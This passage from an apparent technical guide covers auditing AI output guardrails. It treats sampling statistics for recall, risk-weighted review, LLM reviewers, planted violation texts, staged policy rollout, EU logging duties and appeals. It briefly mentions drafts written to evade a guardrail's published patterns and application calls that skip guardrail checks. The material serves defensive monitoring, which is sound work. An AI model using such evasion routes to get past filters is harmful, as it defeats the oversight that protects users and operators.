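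which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for medical trials in which no patient had a side effect. Here the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, which allows for up to 293 misses among the 97,560 answers. Recall could then be as low as

450 / (450 + 293) = 61%,

when it is really 90%. Finding one forbidden answer would suggest about 98 misses and a recall of 82%, but the lower limit would drop to about 49%.

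A larger random sample is rarely practical. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, aim to estimate the share of misses to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence. Reaching that precision in this example would require reading about 64,000 of the 97,560 answers.

Random samples work better when violations are common. Singh and colleagues also read 1,000 random Bluesky posts and judged 27 of them harmful. Bluesky had flagged 6 of the 27, a recall of 22%, though with so few harmful posts the true figure could be from about 11% to 41%. It caught 6 of the 10 posts that fell under its automated labels but none of the 17 that called for a moderator's judgement, and moderators mostly see posts that someone has reported.

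### Reading more where misses are likely

Reviewers can find more misses by reading more of the answers that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 5,000 of the passed answers scored close to it and contain 40 of the 50 misses, while the other 92,560 contain 10. If reviewers read 500 answers from each group, they should find about four misses in the first. Multiplying these by 5,000 / 500 = 10 gives an estimate of 40 for that group and keeps the extra reading from inflating the total.

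The table shows the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true number of misses, for three ways of reading 1,000 answers.

| Near the threshold | Elsewhere | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random from all passed answers | | 70 misses |
| 500 | 500 | 47 misses |
| 800 | 200 | 70 misses |

The last row is no better than a plain random sample. With only 200 answers read from the larger group, each miss found there would count as 463 misses, so the estimate would vary widely from sample to sample.

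Wei and colleagues found that a good design of this sort could cut the reading by up to half. They used a separate classifier to sort the texts, an approach that would also work for a deterministic filter that produces no scores. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias it, because people still make the final judgement.

Pinterest has used a related method daily for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, sample posts with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score. Their samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. In a simulation, using the fourth power of the score instead of the score itself made the estimate's margin of error 2.9 times as wide.

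Reviewing only posts that scored near the threshold can miss some unsafe ones. Singh and colleagues studied 336 unflagged images that closely resembled flagged ones, and found 36 unsafe posts that both Bluesky and a reconstruction of its automatic rules had passed. In 22 of these, the image classifier had given a relevant score of at least 0.55 but below the threshold, which was 0.98 for some categories. In the other 14, the high scores were all in categories that Bluesky's rules didn't use, so such a review could have missed them.

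### When a model does the reviewing

A language model can review far more answers than people can, but even a tiny false positive rate distorts the result when misses are rare. Suppose a model reads all 97,560 passed answers, catches 90% of the forbidden ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags about 143 answers, of which 45 are real misses and 98 are false alarms. Counting all 143 as misses would make the guardrail's recall appear to be 76%.

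Dobi and colleagues describe a standard correction. If m is the share the model flags, r its recall and f its false positive rate, the true share is

(m − f) / (r − f).

With the figures above, this gives 50 misses. But if the operator believed that f was 0.05% instead of 0.1%, it would give 104, and measuring such a small rate takes thousands of labelled answers. In this example, it would be easier to have people read the 143 flagged answers and discard the false alarms. They would still not see the forbidden answers that the model failed to flag, which may be the same ones the guardrail missed.

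Pinterest checks its model against labels from policy experts before launch and sends a random part of each day's sample to people afterwards.

### Planting known violations

An operator can also test the guardrail on texts known to be forbidden. If it blocks 180 out of 200, its recall on such texts is 90%, give or take about 4 points. This estimate is much more precise than the one from the random sample, but it applies only to texts like those tested.

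*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tested a pattern-based guardrail on 29 drafts. Ten were clear violations, eight were clean, and the other 11 were written to get past the guardrail's published patterns. Precision was 73% and recall was 69%. According to the paper, these figures should not be read as rates for ordinary traffic.

Planted texts are most useful for detecting changes in the guardrail. If it blocks 180 of the same 200 texts one week and 150 the next, it has changed, perhaps because the vendor updated it without announcing it. The operator should mark the planted texts in the log so that they don't count towards the ordinary block rate. When reviewers find texts that the guardrail wrongly let through in real use, the operator should add them to the set.

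### Releasing a new policy in stages

Microsoft's *Understand DLP policy deployment and simulation mode* recommends four steps for a new data loss prevention rule: simulate it, tune it, try it on a small group of users and then enforce it for everyone. For an output guardrail, the same approach might look like this:

1. Run the new version in log mode on all traffic while the old version stays in force.
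2. Review the answers on which the two versions disagree.
3. Enforce the new version for about 5% of users.
4. Enforce it for everyone if the block rate and complaints look as expected.

The second step avoids much of the difficulty of measuring recall. Suppose the old version blocked 2,440 answers and the new one would have blocked 1,900, with 1,700 in common. They disagree on 940 answers, of which the old version alone blocked 740 and the new one alone would have blocked 200. Both versions make the same mistakes on all the other answers, so reading the 940 shows which version makes fewer mistakes, although it doesn't reveal the misses they share. In Databricks, the version on trial has to run before the enforced one, because an enforced denial stops later policies from running.

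According to Microsoft's *Learn about data loss prevention simulation mode*, Purview shows simulated matches in a separate dashboard, so they can't be mistaken for real blocks. Databricks puts simulated matches and real blocks in the same table.

Log mode can't show how people react to a block, because nobody is blocked. With the example's error rates, enforcing the policy for 5% of traffic would produce about 122 blocks per 100,000 answers, about 100 of them wrong. That is enough to show whether people understand the message or keep resending the question. The operator should choose the 5% by user rather than by request, because otherwise someone who resends a blocked question will usually get through on the next attempt.

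### Reading a change in the block rate

Wei and colleagues point out that when a platform removes more hate speech, users may be posting more of it, the platform may be searching for it more thoroughly, or its policy may have changed. The fields in a guardrail event can help separate such causes.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One policy's rate jumps when its version number changes | New policy version | Run both versions on the same stored answers |
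| More answers are blocked after a model update, but no more questions | New language model | Put the same questions to both models |
| The rise comes mostly from one new team or tag | New users | Compare the rate for people who used the assistant before and after |
| One policy's rate jumps with no recorded change | Vendor update to the detector | Resend the planted texts |
| Blocks nearly stop while requests continue | The check has stopped running | Count evaluations |

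Small changes in the number of blocks may be due to chance. If nothing had changed, two weeks with 100,000 answers each would usually differ by no more than about 135 blocks, or 5.5%. Real traffic varies more, because one user may send the same blocked question many times. Pinterest alerts an engineer when a weekly change exceeds a limit set for each policy. The engineer's team then has the same posts labelled again and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting that the change is real.

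A steady block rate can also hide a large drop in recall. If recall in the example fell from 90% to 45%, blocks would drop by only 9%, from 2,440 to 2,215, because most blocks were false positives.

### Checks that never ran

A guardrail's records don't cover model calls that skip the guardrail. AWS says its guardrails are optional by default when an application calls a model through Bedrock, its AI service. If a developer leaves the guardrail out of a call, the answer is unfiltered and the log shows no violation. AWS describes an add-on that detects these calls and raises an alert.

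If the log contains every request, an operator can compare the number of requests with the number of evaluations. Databricks records two events per request for a policy that covers both the request and the answer, so 100,000 requests should produce 200,000 events, minus any that an earlier denial prevented. For built-in policies, the events don't show whether they concern the request or the answer, so an auditor has to count them instead of looking for one of each.

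This comparison misses applications that bypass the gateway and call the model directly, because the gateway logs neither a request nor an event for them. The model vendor's bill provides an independent count. If the vendor charged for 120,000 calls and the gateway recorded 100,000, then 20,000 calls bypassed the gateway's checks.

A check can also run but wrongly record a pass because it couldn't read a label, and the counts would still match. The operator can catch this by having a program repeat the Project Bunny test every day, with a labelled dummy document in every place the assistant can search. A company that had done this in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders could have noticed Copilot's early 2026 failure within a day.

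### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but these rules do not yet apply. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards.

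The dates depend on the type of system. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, and Annex I covers AI built into regulated products.

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | Providers, which develop the systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Same dates |
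| 26 | Deployers, which use the systems, must do the same | Same dates |

None of these articles mentions guardrail decisions. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logging of events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring, both after sale and by the deployer. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, interprets the article as calling for a log that can be used to identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. A blocked answer is good evidence of such behaviour, so a high-risk system's guardrail events probably belong in its log, though the Act does not specify this.

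Most company assistants would fall outside the rules. An assistant that answers a purchasing manager's questions about contracts is unlikely to be high-risk, but one that screens job applications would be.

The six-month minimum may conflict with deleting message text after a few weeks. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* both reproduce an exception for other laws, particularly data protection law. Keeping the decision fields for six months and the text for less time might resolve the conflict, but a company with a high-risk system should get legal advice before relying on that.

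The Digital Services Act, another EU law, has applied in full since February 2024. It requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation at least once a year. This duty doesn't include keeping logs, and it concerns what users post, so it wouldn't normally cover a company's internal assistant. Wei and colleagues criticise the word "accuracy". Their ten-keyword filter was 95% accurate on 1.7 million comments but caught only 33% of the toxic ones, and a platform could report just the first figure.

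### Appeals

Of the 1,990 people wrongly blocked in the example, some will give up and some will reword the question. If they can appeal, they can still get the answer, and the operator can learn of the error without having to search for it. hamel.dev describes teams that treat false positives as production bugs.

For appeals to work, the block message should include a reference number that leads to the trace. A person authorized to see the text should decide the appeal, because rerunning a model judge might only produce another unreliable verdict. If the block was wrong, the operator can release the answer, correct the rule or label, and search the log for other people blocked by the same rule. The operator then adds the text to the test set for the next version.

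Appeals can also show that a policy needs a new category. Bluesky applied its label for figurative sexual art mostly to posts that its software had misclassified and whose authors had appealed. The median time from publication to labeling was 10.8 days, and for a quarter of the posts it was more than 43 days. Both figures include the time before the author appealed. An appeal that took that long would not help an employee who needs an answer the same afternoon.

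Appeals are a poor basis for estimating error rates. Few people complain about receiving something they shouldn't have, and users may not notice that a mask has removed something harmless. Dobi and colleagues found that confirmed user reports on Pinterest correlated only weakly with how often people saw violations. Some groups may also appeal less than others, so a low number of appeals from a group doesn't show that the filter treats it well. The operator still needs to review a random sample of blocks.
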